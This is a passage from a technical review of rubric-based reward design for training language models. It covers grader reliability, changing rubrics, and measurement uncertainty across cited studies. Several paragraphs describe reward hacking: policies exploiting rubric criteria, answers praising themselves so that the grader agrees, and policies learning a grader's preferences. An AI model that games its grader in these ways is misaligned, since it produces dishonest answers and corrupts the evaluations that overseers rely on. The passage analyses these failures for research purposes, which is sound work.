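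In Verma's experiments, an ungated sum did worse than the gated reward. Replacing the gate with a constant, the closest test of reweighting, gave the worst result of four altered designs. But the measurements are uncertain. Verma warns that early tests used only about 36 questions per data set. If the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% comes from six such sets, its margin of error is about 8 points, which is larger than the fall. Two later tests of another version of the policy, each with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

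Adding a criterion can correct a ranking that reweighting can't. Suppose an exploit meets every criterion in a 10-point rubric, while an honest answer earns 8 points. No positive weights can put the honest answer ahead. If a new 3-point criterion is added that only the honest answer meets, the honest answer scores 11/13, or 0.85, and the exploit scores 10/13, or 0.77. In Verma's case, the reward already had a term for correctness, so the problem was how the terms combined.

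Criteria against gaming were among the more common groups that Rezaei and colleagues added, at about 8% of samples. Their benchmarks do not measure how often the policy gamed its rubric before and after revision, so the claim that revision stops exploits as they appear remains largely untested in their work.

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubrics which change during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, and argues for guarding against reward hacking before training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also revises rubrics without waiting for the policy's outputs, by comparing the rubrics on pairs of synthetic answers. Such methods can catch a fault in a rubric before the policy learns to exploit it, but only if the synthetic answers expose it.

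### One long run and a fallible grader

Most of the reward searches for robots train a new policy for every candidate reward. Repeating a language model's training that often would take far more compute, since the final DR Tulu run alone used 27,000 GPU hours. The rubric therefore changes while the same policy keeps learning. In PPO, changing the reward makes the value estimates outdated. GRPO avoids this problem because it only compares answers with one another.

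The training reward also stops measuring progress when the rubrics change. In *DRACO*, the average reward was about 95% with fixed rubrics and between 67% and 74% with changing ones, because the system looks for criteria that at least one answer will probably fail. Answers from *DRACO*'s full method scored 91.3% when graded with the fixed rubrics. To measure progress, designers need a separate test that stays the same throughout training.

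A simulator's success test checks the positions of objects, but a grader reads text that the policy wrote, so the policy can learn to influence the grader. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers praised themselves as the most relevant advice, and the grader often agreed. A new criterion is also little use if the grader cannot tell whether an answer meets it. Rezaei and colleagues compared several graders with human markers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The graders averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones.

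Training can still work with a weaker grader. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both to write and to grade the criteria, the policy gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But they found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that some policies had learned the training grader's preferences. Testing with the same grader would hide this problem. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade in both training and testing, although their multiple-choice results on GPQA-Diamond depend much less on a grader's preferences.
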